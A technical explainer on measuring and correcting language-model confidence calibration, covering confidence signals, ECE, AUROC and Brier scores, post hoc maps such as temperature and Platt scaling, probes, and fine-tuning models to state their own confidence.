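# Trained-in calibration versus post hoc recalibration of language model confidence

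## What does it mean for a language model's confidence to be calibrated?

A language model's confidence is calibrated if, over a set of answers, it matches how often the model is right. Suppose a model answers a thousand questions and gives every answer a confidence of 70%. Its confidence is calibrated if about 700 of those answers are right. If only 500 are right, the model is overconfident, and a user who relies on the stated figure will trust too many wrong answers.

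Researchers use "confidence" loosely for any number or phrase that someone reads as the chance that an answer is right. It need not correspond to anything the model believes. If it is calibrated, a user can accept the answers that are probably right and pass the doubtful ones to an expert.

Models are often poorly calibrated. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges developers to train models to be consistent with themselves, cites a growing body of work that finds modern models systematically overconfident. It adds that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) offers a reason this can happen when the reward is based on human preferences. Training then shifts probability towards the answers people like best, without keeping it in line with how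 often each possible answer occurs.

### Four signals that people read as confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible token. The simplest signal of its confidence in an answer is the probability it gave the answer's tokens. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several versions in use, including the probability of a single answer token, the likelihood of the whole sequence, and a likelihood adjusted for length.

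Token probabilities work best when the answer is a single letter. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave models of up to 52 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and the largest models' probabilities matched their accuracy well. But both accuracy and calibration dropped when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above". Free-form answers are harder because the probability spreads over different wordings. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer but split the probability, so a low probability may only mean that there are many ways to phrase the answer. Access is also a problem, because companies that offer a model over the internet often do not release its token probabilities, as Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliable and Responsible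 Foundation Models*.

Measuring agreement between repeated samples requires only the finished text. The researcher asks the same question several times, with some randomness in generation, and uses the share of samples that give the most common answer as the confidence. Tian and colleagues drew ten samples per question and had another language model decide whether two differently worded answers meant the same thing. They also tried twenty samples with one model, which did not help noticeably. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) explains the intuition that a confident model should give stable answers. But stable answers can still be false, since a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it in all ten samples. Yang and colleagues estimate that some multiple-sample methods also add 2 to 20 times the computation of an ordinary reply, or more.

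Kadavath and colleagues introduced a confidence signal called P(True). The researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and takes the probability of "True". *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes a current version in which the prompt contains the model's full response, option A stands for "True", and the probability of the token "A" is the confidence. The final judgement is one token long, which avoids the problem that the same answer can be worded in many ways. However, Kadavath and colleagues found that models tend to overrate the plausibility of their own samples, and that showing the model several of its other attempts first improved the judgement.

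Verbalized confidence is confidence that the model writes in its output, such as "80%". A user can ask for it with the answer or in a later turn, and can ask for words instead of a number. Tian and colleagues had models choose from phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely", then converted each phrase to a number using a survey of 123 people. Any model that produces text can provide verbalized confidence, but it is less clear whether the number reflects anything inside the model. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that models may be imitating how people express certainty in the training text.

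The signals can also be combined. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) begins the model's written confidence with "0." and then averages the ten possible next digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

### Measuring the match

Every measure of calibration needs an answer key. Someone has to mark each answer right or wrong, and the model under test cannot supply those marks for itself. Let $c_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence is perfectly calibrated if, at every level $p$,

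$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p.$$

Calibration is a property of a group of answers, because a single answer given with 70% confidence can be right or wrong without showing that 70% was a mistake. Calibration also depends on what the confidence refers to. P(True) concerns one particular answer, while *Position* describes a variant in which the model estimates its chances of being correct before it answers, and the researcher compares that estimate with the model's accuracy over repeated attempts at the same question.

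To illustrate the standard measures of calibration, suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to ten answers, six of which are right, and 60% confidence to another ten, five of which are right.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into groups ("bins") of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

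Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, and $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. A lower ECE indicates better calibration. In the example the gaps are 0.30 and 0.10, each with half the weight, so the ECE is 0.20.

Published ECE figures are not always comparable. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions and take the absolute gap, as in the formula above. Tian and colleagues describe a version with squared gaps, which would change the example's ECE from 0.20 to 0.05.

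A worse problem is that ECE can be perfect when the confidence is useless. Tian and colleagues point out that a system guessing at random between two options, and stating 50% each time, has an ECE of zero. It is right half the time, as stated, but its confidence gives no hint of which half. What is missing is discrimination: how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. The usual measure is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

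$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

The example has 11 right answers and 9 wrong ones, which makes 99 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 30 pairs (six right answers at 90% against five wrong ones at 60%) and the lower confidence in 20. The other 49 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives (30 + 24.5) / 99, or about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The model is overconfident, and its confidence is also nearly useless for identifying errors.

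The Brier score is sensitive to both faults. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and again lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

At 90% confidence, the squared error is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. At 60%, it is 0.16 for a right answer and 0.36 for a wrong one. The squared errors for the twenty answers add up to 5.9, so the Brier score, which is their average, is 0.295. Stating 50% for every answer would have given a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.25, so by this measure a user would do better to ignore the model's confidence.

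The Brier score belongs to a family called proper scoring rules, which matter later because a developer can train a model on them. A score is proper if its expected value is best when the stated probability equals the true one. Suppose an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the model states $p$. The expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term does not depend on what the model states, and the first is zero only at $p = q$. The model therefore minimizes its expected penalty by stating its true chance of being right, and stating anything else raises that penalty by the square of the difference. Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, a model with a 60% chance of being right would expect a penalty of 0.48 for stating 60% and only 0.40 for stating 100%, so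 training on it would teach the model to exaggerate.

ECE is not a proper scoring rule either. In the example, 11 of the 20 answers are right, so a model that stated 55% confidence in every answer would have an ECE of zero without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score would also improve, to about 0.248, but its AUROC would fall to 0.5. A claim of better calibration therefore means little without a measure of discrimination.

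Proper scoring rules assume a system that outputs a number, but a language model outputs text such as "Confidence: 80%". *ConfTuner* (2025) adapts them to text with a score that is best when the model writes the available confidence token nearest to the true probability. For example, an answer with a 0.667 chance of being right should come with "67%".

Researchers have used these measures to compare the signals, but they have not agreed on which is best. Tian and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and found an ECE of 0.068 for verbalized confidence, 0.140 for agreement between samples and 0.164 for P(True). *Same Answer, Different Confidence* contrasts this result with two other studies. Ni and colleagues found token probabilities better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found agreement between samples better than verbalized confidence. The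 paper's own experiments suggest that these findings conflict partly because the ranking can change with the way the comparison is measured, even for the same answers. The 2023 figures come from models that are long out of date, and they are best read as one result under one protocol.

### How often current models guess

The need for usable confidence has not gone away as models have improved. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, runs a benchmark of hard factual questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version: 6,000 questions on 42 topics, with no search tools allowed. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and that giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one. A second model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. What the firm calls the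 hallucination rate is

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{not attempted}},$$

or how often the model gave a wrong answer among the questions it did not get right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition, keeps this formula but drops questions that had become too easy.

When leading models can't get a question right, they differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer rather than hold back. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, against 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at their maximum effort settings. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) put OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%, also at maximum effort. These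 rates exclude the questions a model answered correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% correctly, so its 11% comes to fewer than five wrong answers per hundred questions. Even so, some of the strongest models available gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions they could not get right, despite instructions to hold back when unsure.

A guessing rate mostly measures how readily a model answers, not how well calibrated it is, although Jackson and colleagues use the phrase "knowledge calibration" for what their benchmark tests. The models in the benchmark state no confidence that could be compared with their accuracy. A model that attempts every question, states 30% confidence in each answer, and gets 30% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100% if none of its answers is partly correct. A model that declines every question scores 0% and has no confidence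 to check. The late-2026 figures therefore show how much a user could gain from a trustworthy confidence attached to each answer, but not how trustworthy these models' confidence would be if someone asked for it.

### Where a correction can sit

When a model's confidence doesn't match its accuracy, a developer can put the correction in one of three places. One is a fixed map, a formula that converts each confidence score to a new one. A common example is temperature scaling, which adjusts all the probabilities using a single fitted number. Because the score is the map's only input, every 0.9 becomes the same new value, whether the question was about chemistry or football.

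Another is an external classifier, a separate model or small probe trained to predict whether the first model's answer is right. It can use more than the score, such as the wording of the question or the first model's internal activity. Yang and colleagues describe an early case in which Mielke and colleagues trained a small auxiliary network to predict how much confidence a conversational system should express.

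Further training can also build the correction into the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. This changes what the model itself writes, so users need no extra component. In another case from the same survey, Lin and colleagues did this by training GPT-3 to state its uncertainty on mathematics problems.

Post hoc recalibration, whether by a fixed map or an external classifier, leaves the finished model unchanged, while trained-in calibration changes its weights. The choice between them depends partly on which correction transfers better to new tasks, because developers fit or train every correction on questions whose answers they already have, and users then ask about other things. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tests a training method called CalibSFT on both familiar and new kinds of task. With confidence averaged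 over several attempts at each question, CalibSFT cut ECE from 0.176 to 0.097 on familiar tasks and from 0.305 to 0.182 on new ones. The training also helped on new tasks, but the model's ECE there was still about as large as it had been on familiar tasks before the training.

The other question is whose confidence the result expresses. If a model writes "90%" and an analyst's formula replaces it with a lower figure, the lower figure may accurately reflect how likely the answer is to be right, but the model still writes "90%". The new number could be the model's own degree of belief, which philosophers call a credence, recovered through a better reading of its output. It could equally be the analyst's estimate of how often such a model is right. Training the correction in makes the model write the better number itself, but even if that number is accurate, it may not be the model's own credence.

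## How does a correction from outside work, and what can it not repair?

A developer first asks the model questions with known answers and records each reply's confidence $c$ and whether it was correct, $y$. These records form the calibration set. The developer then fits a fixed map $g$ so that the corrected confidence, $\hat{c} = g(c)$, matches $y$ more closely across the set, and applies $g$ to the confidence of every later answer.

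### Temperature, Platt and isotonic maps

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling work on log-odds instead of percentages. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. A confidence of 50% has log-odds of zero, and anything lower has negative log-odds. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

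where $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one positive number $T$, the temperature:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{logit}(c)}{T}\right).$$

At $T = 2$, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so a stated 90% becomes 75%. Temperatures above 1 pull every confidence towards 50%, and temperatures below 1 push it away. Developers usually choose the $T$ that minimizes the negative log-likelihood on the calibration set,

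$$-\sum_i \bigl[\,y_i \ln \hat{c}_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-\hat{c}_i)\,\bigr],$$

which is a proper scoring rule and penalizes confident mistakes heavily. This temperature is separate from the one that controls randomness when a model generates text.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for classifiers, which compute a raw score (a logit) for every possible category. The method divides all the logits by $T$ before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. On one image classifier with 100 categories, fitting this single number cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method that fits about ten thousand numbers, raised ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the calibration set.

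Temperature scaling adjusts logits, which a model that writes "90%" doesn't supply. In *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024) warn against using the stated probabilities as if they were logits. If a model states 99% for one option and 1% for the other, a softmax turns those figures into about 73% and 27%. In one test on film reviews, the stated probabilities were overconfident, which calls for a temperature above 1, but the extra softmax flattened them so much that the best temperature was 0.31. Taking logarithms of the stated probabilities first avoids the problem. With that step, temperature scaling cut ECE from 14.5% to 7.2% for Claude 2 on sorting requests to a voice assistant. Claude 3 Sonnet was underconfident about film reviews, so its best temperature was 0.64, and its ECE fell from 5.2% to 1.0%.

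No temperature can lower a stated confidence of 100%, because its log-odds are infinite. The developer first has to replace it with a figure slightly below 100%.

Platt scaling adds a second fitted number:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\bigl(a\,\mathrm{logit}(c) + b\bigr).$$

In Platt scaling, the slope $a$ stretches or shrinks the log-odds, and $b$ shifts them all up or down. Temperature scaling is the special case with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. Dividing by a positive number never changes the sign of the log-odds, so temperature scaling can bring a stated 90% as close to 50% as the developer likes, but never below it. Platt scaling can lower it to 30% because it can also shift the log-odds.

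Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error, $\sum_i (g(c_i) - y_i)^2$, without assuming a formula for the curve. The algorithm sorts the answers by confidence and computes the accuracy at each level. Wherever a lower level is more accurate than the level above it, the algorithm merges the two and assigns both their pooled accuracy. It repeats this until accuracy never falls as confidence rises. The result can follow a curve of almost any rising shape, but each step's accuracy is estimated only from the answers in that step, so it is unreliable when there are few.

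Beta calibration resembles Platt scaling but gives $\ln c$ and $\ln(1-c)$ separate weights, so it can bend differently near 0% and near 100%. Spline calibration joins polynomial pieces into a smooth curve. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin and does not require the corrected values to rise with the original confidence. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) applies temperature, Platt, beta and isotonic maps to both the token probabilities and the verbalized confidence of Llama-3.3-70B. Maps can also assign numbers to phrases such as "likely". Tian and colleagues replaced the survey value for each phrase with GPT-3.5's accuracy on held-out questions where it used that phrase. This cut ECE from 0.306 to 0.125 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

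### What the map changes in the twenty-answer example

In the earlier example, a model gave ten answers at 90% confidence, six of them right, and ten at 60%, five of them right. Its ECE was 0.20, its Brier score 0.295 and its AUROC about 0.55.

Platt scaling fitted to these answers gives $a \approx 0.23$ and $b \approx -0.09$, which maps 90% to 60% and 60% to 50%. Isotonic regression gives the same two values, since they are the accuracies of the two groups and already increase with confidence. ECE drops to zero. Temperature scaling alone comes close. The best temperature, about 5.6, gives 59.7% and 51.8%, but temperature scaling cannot bring the lower group down to 50%.

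The Brier score falls only to 0.245. The reason becomes clear when the score is split into two parts. If a share $w_k$ of the answers has stated confidence $p_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, then

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \sum_k w_k (p_k - a_k)^2 + \sum_k w_k\, a_k(1-a_k).$$

The first sum measures miscalibration. In the example it is 0.05, and the map removes all of it. The second sum, 0.245, depends only on how the model sorted its answers into groups, so relabelling the groups does not change it. Even after a perfect correction, this model's confidence is barely more useful than stating 55% every time, which would score 0.248.

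The perfect score also overstates how well the map works, because the test used the same answers as the fit. A fair test needs new questions, since an observed accuracy of 60% in a group of ten answers has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

### Why the ranking of answers survives

The AUROC in the example stays at 0.55, as it would under any strictly increasing map. If $g$ is strictly increasing, then $c_i > c_j$ exactly when $g(c_i) > g(c_j)$, and equal confidences stay equal. AUROC depends only on whether each right answer has higher, lower or equal confidence compared with each wrong one, and $g$ changes none of these comparisons.

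The same argument applies to decisions about which answers to withhold. Suppose a user accepts answers with confidence of at least $t$ and passes the rest to an expert. The share of questions on which the user accepts the model's answer is the coverage. After the correction, the threshold $g(t)$ picks out

$$\{i : g(c_i) \ge g(t)\} = \{i : c_i \ge t\},$$

which is the set the user accepted before. Every combination of coverage and accuracy that was available before the correction is still available afterwards, and no new one appears. At 50% coverage in the example, the user gets ten answers with four mistakes among them, with or without the map.

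A corrected number can still help the user decide what share of answers to accept. Someone who wants at least 75% of accepted answers to be right would have accepted the ten answers marked 90% and found four of them wrong. After the correction, those answers are marked 60%, so the user would reject all ten.

The proof covers only maps of a single score with a positive slope; a Platt fit with a negative slope would reverse the whole order. It also does not cover the original form of temperature scaling when a question has three or more options. That form keeps the same top option within each question, so accuracy does not change, but it can change how questions rank by confidence, because the new top score also depends on the scores of the other options. Suppose a model gives one question's options 62%, 19% and 19%, and another's 60%, 39% and 1%. At $T = 2$ the top options fall to about 47%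 and 52%, so the second question now ranks above the first.

Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two answers by confidence, but its flat steps can give the same value to answers that originally had different scores. If three quarters of the answers share one value and a user wants to accept only half of all answers, the recalibrated scores provide no way to choose among the tied answers. Merging two confidence levels can raise AUROC slightly if answers at the higher level were less accurate, and lower it if they were more accurate.

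### How well fixed maps work on language models

A fixed map can do little for a model whose confidence does not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with Qwen2.5-7B, trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers and ignored confidence. The test used MedQA, a set of four-option questions from medical licensing exams. The goal was to withhold enough answers that 75% of the rest would be right. Keeping only answers with a stated confidence of 100%, the strictest threshold, gave an accuracy of only 66.6% on the validation questions.

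The best temperature, about 47.9, compressed stated confidences from between 0.5 and 1.0 to between roughly 0.50 and 0.62. The new values were much closer to the truth, but accuracy at the strictest threshold was still 66.6%, and the 75% target still could not be met.

The top of that band also depends heavily on how the researchers handled a stated 100%. At a temperature of 47.9, a stated 99% becomes about 52%. Only a confidence with log-odds of about 23, within about one ten-billionth of certainty, becomes 62%. So nearly all of the gap between the corrected values for "99%" and "100%" comes from the number used in place of 100%.

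Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested fixed maps more widely, on eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA. Each map used 200 calibration questions. In all 22 pairs of model and task, the median stated confidence was between 80% and 100%, whether or not the model was good at the task.

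Temperature scaling could not calibrate some of these models. It cannot move a confidence from above 50% to below it, so if a model always states more than 50% and is right less than half the time, its ECE must stay above one half minus its accuracy. Qwen2.5-0.5B was right on 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions, which gives a lower bound of 0.276, and its ECE after temperature scaling was 0.283. In eight of the 22 pairs, the search for a temperature reached its upper limit of 100. Five of those eight ended with an ECE within one percentage point of the lower bound, and the other three within about three points.

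Platt scaling lowered ECE in 21 of the 22 pairs. The exception, Qwen2.5-14B on the science questions, was already well calibrated, and its ECE rose slightly from 0.023 to 0.033. For Gemma3-1B on the same questions, ECE was 0.687 before correction, 0.262 after temperature scaling and 0.030 after Platt scaling. Isotonic regression did about as well as Platt scaling on ECE, but it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases it left only one.

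Even after recalibration, confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong, with AUROC ranging from 0.468 to 0.655 across the pairs. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly and had an ECE of only 0.051 after Platt scaling, but its AUROC was 0.509, so its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones hardly better than chance. Shen also tested whether the calibration questions could be used to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that at most 20% of accepted answers would be wrong. This was possible for only three of the 22 pairs, and for none at a limit of 10%.

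In other studies, too, the shift in Platt scaling is often what matters for verbalized confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.568 for Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.302 and Platt scaling to 0.008. The same model was far less overconfident on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and there the two methods did about equally well, at 0.021 and 0.026. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) also found temperature scaling generally ineffective, while replacing Platt scaling with isotonic regression or histogram binning changed ECE by at most 0.03. One temperature was usually enough for the image classifiers of 2017, which were mostly right and somewhat overconfident. A small language model that states 90% confidence but is right a quarter of the time needs a correction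 that crosses 50%, which temperature scaling cannot make.

A fitted correction also works on new questions if they come from the same source. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, fitted Platt scaling to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one half of a set of MMLU questions and tested it on the other half. ECE fell from 0.190 to 0.091 on the first half and from 0.183 to 0.090 on the second. The remaining error was just as large on the questions used for the fit, so it came from the two-parameter curve having the wrong shape, not from overfitting. For an image classifier, temperature scaling cut ECE on the held-out half from 0.262 to 0.030.

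The calibration set can be small. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) found that isotonic regression often worked with as few as 50 labelled examples on mathematics questions, although the number needed varied with the dataset's difficulty. A later section covers how these maps perform on other kinds of question.

### Corrections that use more than the score

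A correction that treats every stated 90% alike is limited when the model deserves more trust on some questions than on others. In Shen's study, the best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. A stated 90% should therefore become about 91% on a science question and 56% on a TruthfulQA question. A correction that uses a different temperature for each set would rank that TruthfulQA answer below a science answer stated at 80%, reversing the model's order. Although the map for each set is strictly increasing, the two combined do not form a single increasing map.

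*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* applies a simple form of this idea by sorting inputs into clusters and fitting a separate Platt map to each. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead adds a small network to an already trained language model. The network predicts a separate temperature for each token from the model's last hidden state, which is the list of numbers the model uses to compute its next-token probabilities.

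They trained this network on a general set of instructions with reference responses. Training raised the probability of the model's most likely token when it matched the reference, and pushed the probabilities towards uniform when it did not. The network thus learned to flatten the distribution where the model tends to be wrong. It changes only the temperature, so the most likely token stays the same.

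On MMLU, this cut the ECE of Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.298 to 0.125, compared with 0.270 for a single temperature. But for the 13-billion-parameter version on TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.061 while the Brier score stayed at 0.200. Since calibration improved and the Brier score did not, the confidence probably became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. This can happen because the method can change how answers are ranked by confidence.

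It is also unclear how well a network can predict the right temperature. *Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* (2026) tried something similar for a different purpose, matching the probabilities of a small model that drafts text to those of a larger model that checks it. Choosing the best temperature for each token with hindsight would have helped considerably, but the trained predictors did no better than a single temperature for all tokens.

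Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, predict one temperature for a whole dataset. Their small network reads the language model's internal features for each prompt, proposes a temperature, and averages the proposals:

$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \psi\bigl(\phi(x_n)\bigr),$$

where $\phi(x_n)$ stands for the features of prompt $x_n$ and $\psi$ is the small network. The network learns from several tasks with known answers. For a new task it needs only the prompts, and it slows the model down by about 0.5%. In their experiments one temperature per dataset calibrated better than one per question. The price is that Thermometer can reorder answers from different datasets but, like any single temperature, does little to the order within one.

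An external classifier does without a temperature. To build one, a developer runs the language model on questions with known answers, marks each answer right or wrong, and trains a second model to predict the mark. If the second model is a simple formula applied to the first model's hidden state, researchers call it a probe. A linear probe computes

$$\hat{c} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, often the last token of the answer, and training picks the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimize the negative log-likelihood. The formula looks like Platt scaling, but it takes thousands of inputs instead of one. Other classifiers read only the text of the question and answer. Ma and colleagues mention recent versions in which the classifier is itself a language model.

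Extra input can help a correction separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the twenty answers in the example came from two subjects, and nine of the ten football answers were right but only two of the ten chemistry answers were. A classifier that uses only the subject, not the model's stated confidence, could give football answers 90% and chemistry answers 20%. Its ECE would be zero, like the Platt map's, but its AUROC would be about 0.85 instead of 0.55, and its Brier score would be 0.125 instead of 0.245.

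These corrections differ in what a developer has to label and how much access to the model they require:

| Correction | What it uses | Labels needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed map | One confidence score | Right-or-wrong marks, often 50 to 200 | The score |
| Adaptive Temperature Scaling | Hidden state at each token | Reference responses to general instructions | Hidden states and logits |
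| Thermometer | Features of many prompts | Answers for other tasks, none for the new one | Internal features and logits |
| Probe | Hidden state | Right-or-wrong marks, usually far more than for a fixed map | Hidden states |
| Text classifier | Question and answer | Right-or-wrong marks, usually far more than for a fixed map | Text only |

Users of commercial models can't use most of these methods, since a company that withholds token probabilities is unlikely to release hidden states. They can only apply a fixed map to the verbalized confidence or use a classifier that takes the text as input.

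A probe trained on too few labels can overfit, as matrix scaling did. A hidden state usually contains thousands of numbers, so even a linear probe has thousands of weights, and 200 marked answers are far too few to determine them without strong constraints. The probe may fit chance patterns in its training questions, which will then reorder later answers for no good reason. A Platt map fitted to the same 200 answers can make confidence too high or too low, but it preserves the order of the answers as long as its slope is positive.

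## How is a model taught by example to state its own confidence?

A developer can teach a model to state its confidence through supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples, each with a question, an answer and a confidence. Training raises the probability of every token in the examples, so the model learns to imitate whatever confidences they contain. An answer key shows whether an answer is right, but nobody knows the right confidence for a single answer, so the developer has to construct the target confidences.

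### Ways to build a target

Suppose a developer asks a model for 23 × 47 ten times. The model writes 1,081, which is right, six times, and 1,071 four times. On two-digit multiplications in general it is right 30% of the time. The label in the training example then depends on the developer's method:

| Target | Label for "1,081" | Label for "1,071" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on questions of this type | 30% | 30% |
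| Agreement (share of samples with the same answer) | 60% | 40% |
| Success rate on this question | 60% | 60% |
| Right or wrong | 100% | 0% |
| Agreement, corrected by a fitted map | 45% | 25% |

For the last row, we assume that the developer has checked many other questions and found that answers with 60% agreement are right 45% of the time, and answers with 40% agreement are right 25% of the time.

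Accuracy by question type ignores differences between questions of the same type. Agreement among the model's answers needs no answer key, but it gives a high confidence label to mistakes the model repeats. The success rate on each question avoids that problem, but it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same label.

Right-or-wrong labels distinguish the two answers, but a model that imitates them as text does not learn to state its confidence accurately. If it has a two-in-three chance of being right, a perfect imitator writes "100%" two thirds of the time and "0%" otherwise. If it always writes its most probable token, it writes "100%" whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. A developer using these labels therefore has to read the confidence from the token's probability or train with a different loss.

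Some developers have used other signals as confidence labels. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* compares several kinds of label on one set of mathematics answers. When the labels came from the average likelihood of the answer's tokens, 91% of them fell between 0.7 and 0.9 and none was below 0.6, although half of the answers were wrong. Training on such labels gives a model almost no examples of low confidence.

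### Accuracy by question type: GPT-3 and arithmetic

The earliest of these experiments based its confidence targets on the model's accuracy on each type of question. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on CalibratedMath, their set of arithmetic problems. It has 21 tasks, such as addition, rounding and finding remainders, which they divided further by the number of digits and the way the numbers were written. Some of these sub-tasks were predictably harder for GPT-3 than others.

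Lin and colleagues had GPT-3 answer 100 questions for each sub-task in addition and subtraction. They used its accuracy on the sub-task, as a whole percentage, as the confidence label for all 100 answers, giving about 10,000 examples. They acknowledge that this produces some poor labels. For example, "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low confidence because most two-digit multiplications are hard for GPT-3. They stopped training after about 2,700 examples because, after that, the model kept getting closer to the sub-task averages but its Brier score on individual questions no longer improved.

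They then tested the model on two sets of new problems. Multi-answer questions, such as "Name any prime number below 208", have many correct answers and were much easier for GPT-3, whose median accuracy across tasks was 65%, compared with 21% on the training problems. A model that kept stating its usual confidence levels from training would therefore be underconfident on these questions. Multiply-divide questions were somewhat harder than the training problems.

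The comparison included two kinds of confidence taken from token probabilities. One was the probability of GPT-3's answer, with no further training. For the other, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on right-or-wrong labels and read off the probability it gave to "True". A constant baseline assigned every answer the single confidence that scored best on the training problems. The calibration error below is like ECE, with equal numbers of answers in each bin:

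| Source of confidence | Multi-answer: Brier | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to write numbers | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Trained to write words | 0.290 | 0.240 | 0.127 | 0.106 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Trained probability of "True" | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
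| Constant | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that written confidence generalizes reasonably well to both sets. Their results support this better for Multi-answer, where written confidence did best by a wide margin, although it was still too low. On Multiply-divide, written confidence had the worst calibration error, its Brier score was no better than the constant's, and both confidences taken from token probabilities did better.

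The range of labels in training also mattered. When the researchers trained on Multiply-divide instead, few labels were above 50%, and the calibration error of the model's written numbers on Multi-answer rose to 0.407. The model seemed to write only the exact percentages that had appeared in its training examples.

GPT-3 is unlikely to have simply copied the way people express doubt, because the labels came from its own accuracy, and different arithmetic problems are hard for it than for people. In the version where GPT-3 gave its confidence in words, the researchers replaced "lowest" to "highest" with arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam", and the results were very slightly better. So the model could learn what each label meant from the examples alone.

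The model could still have learned a simple rule, such as giving lower confidence for longer numbers. To test this, Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression on the number of digits, the operation and the number format. On Multiply-divide, the regression's Brier score was clearly worse than that of the model trained to state its confidence in words (0.177 against 0.127). On Multi-answer the scores were close (0.297 against 0.290), although the regression had a higher calibration error.

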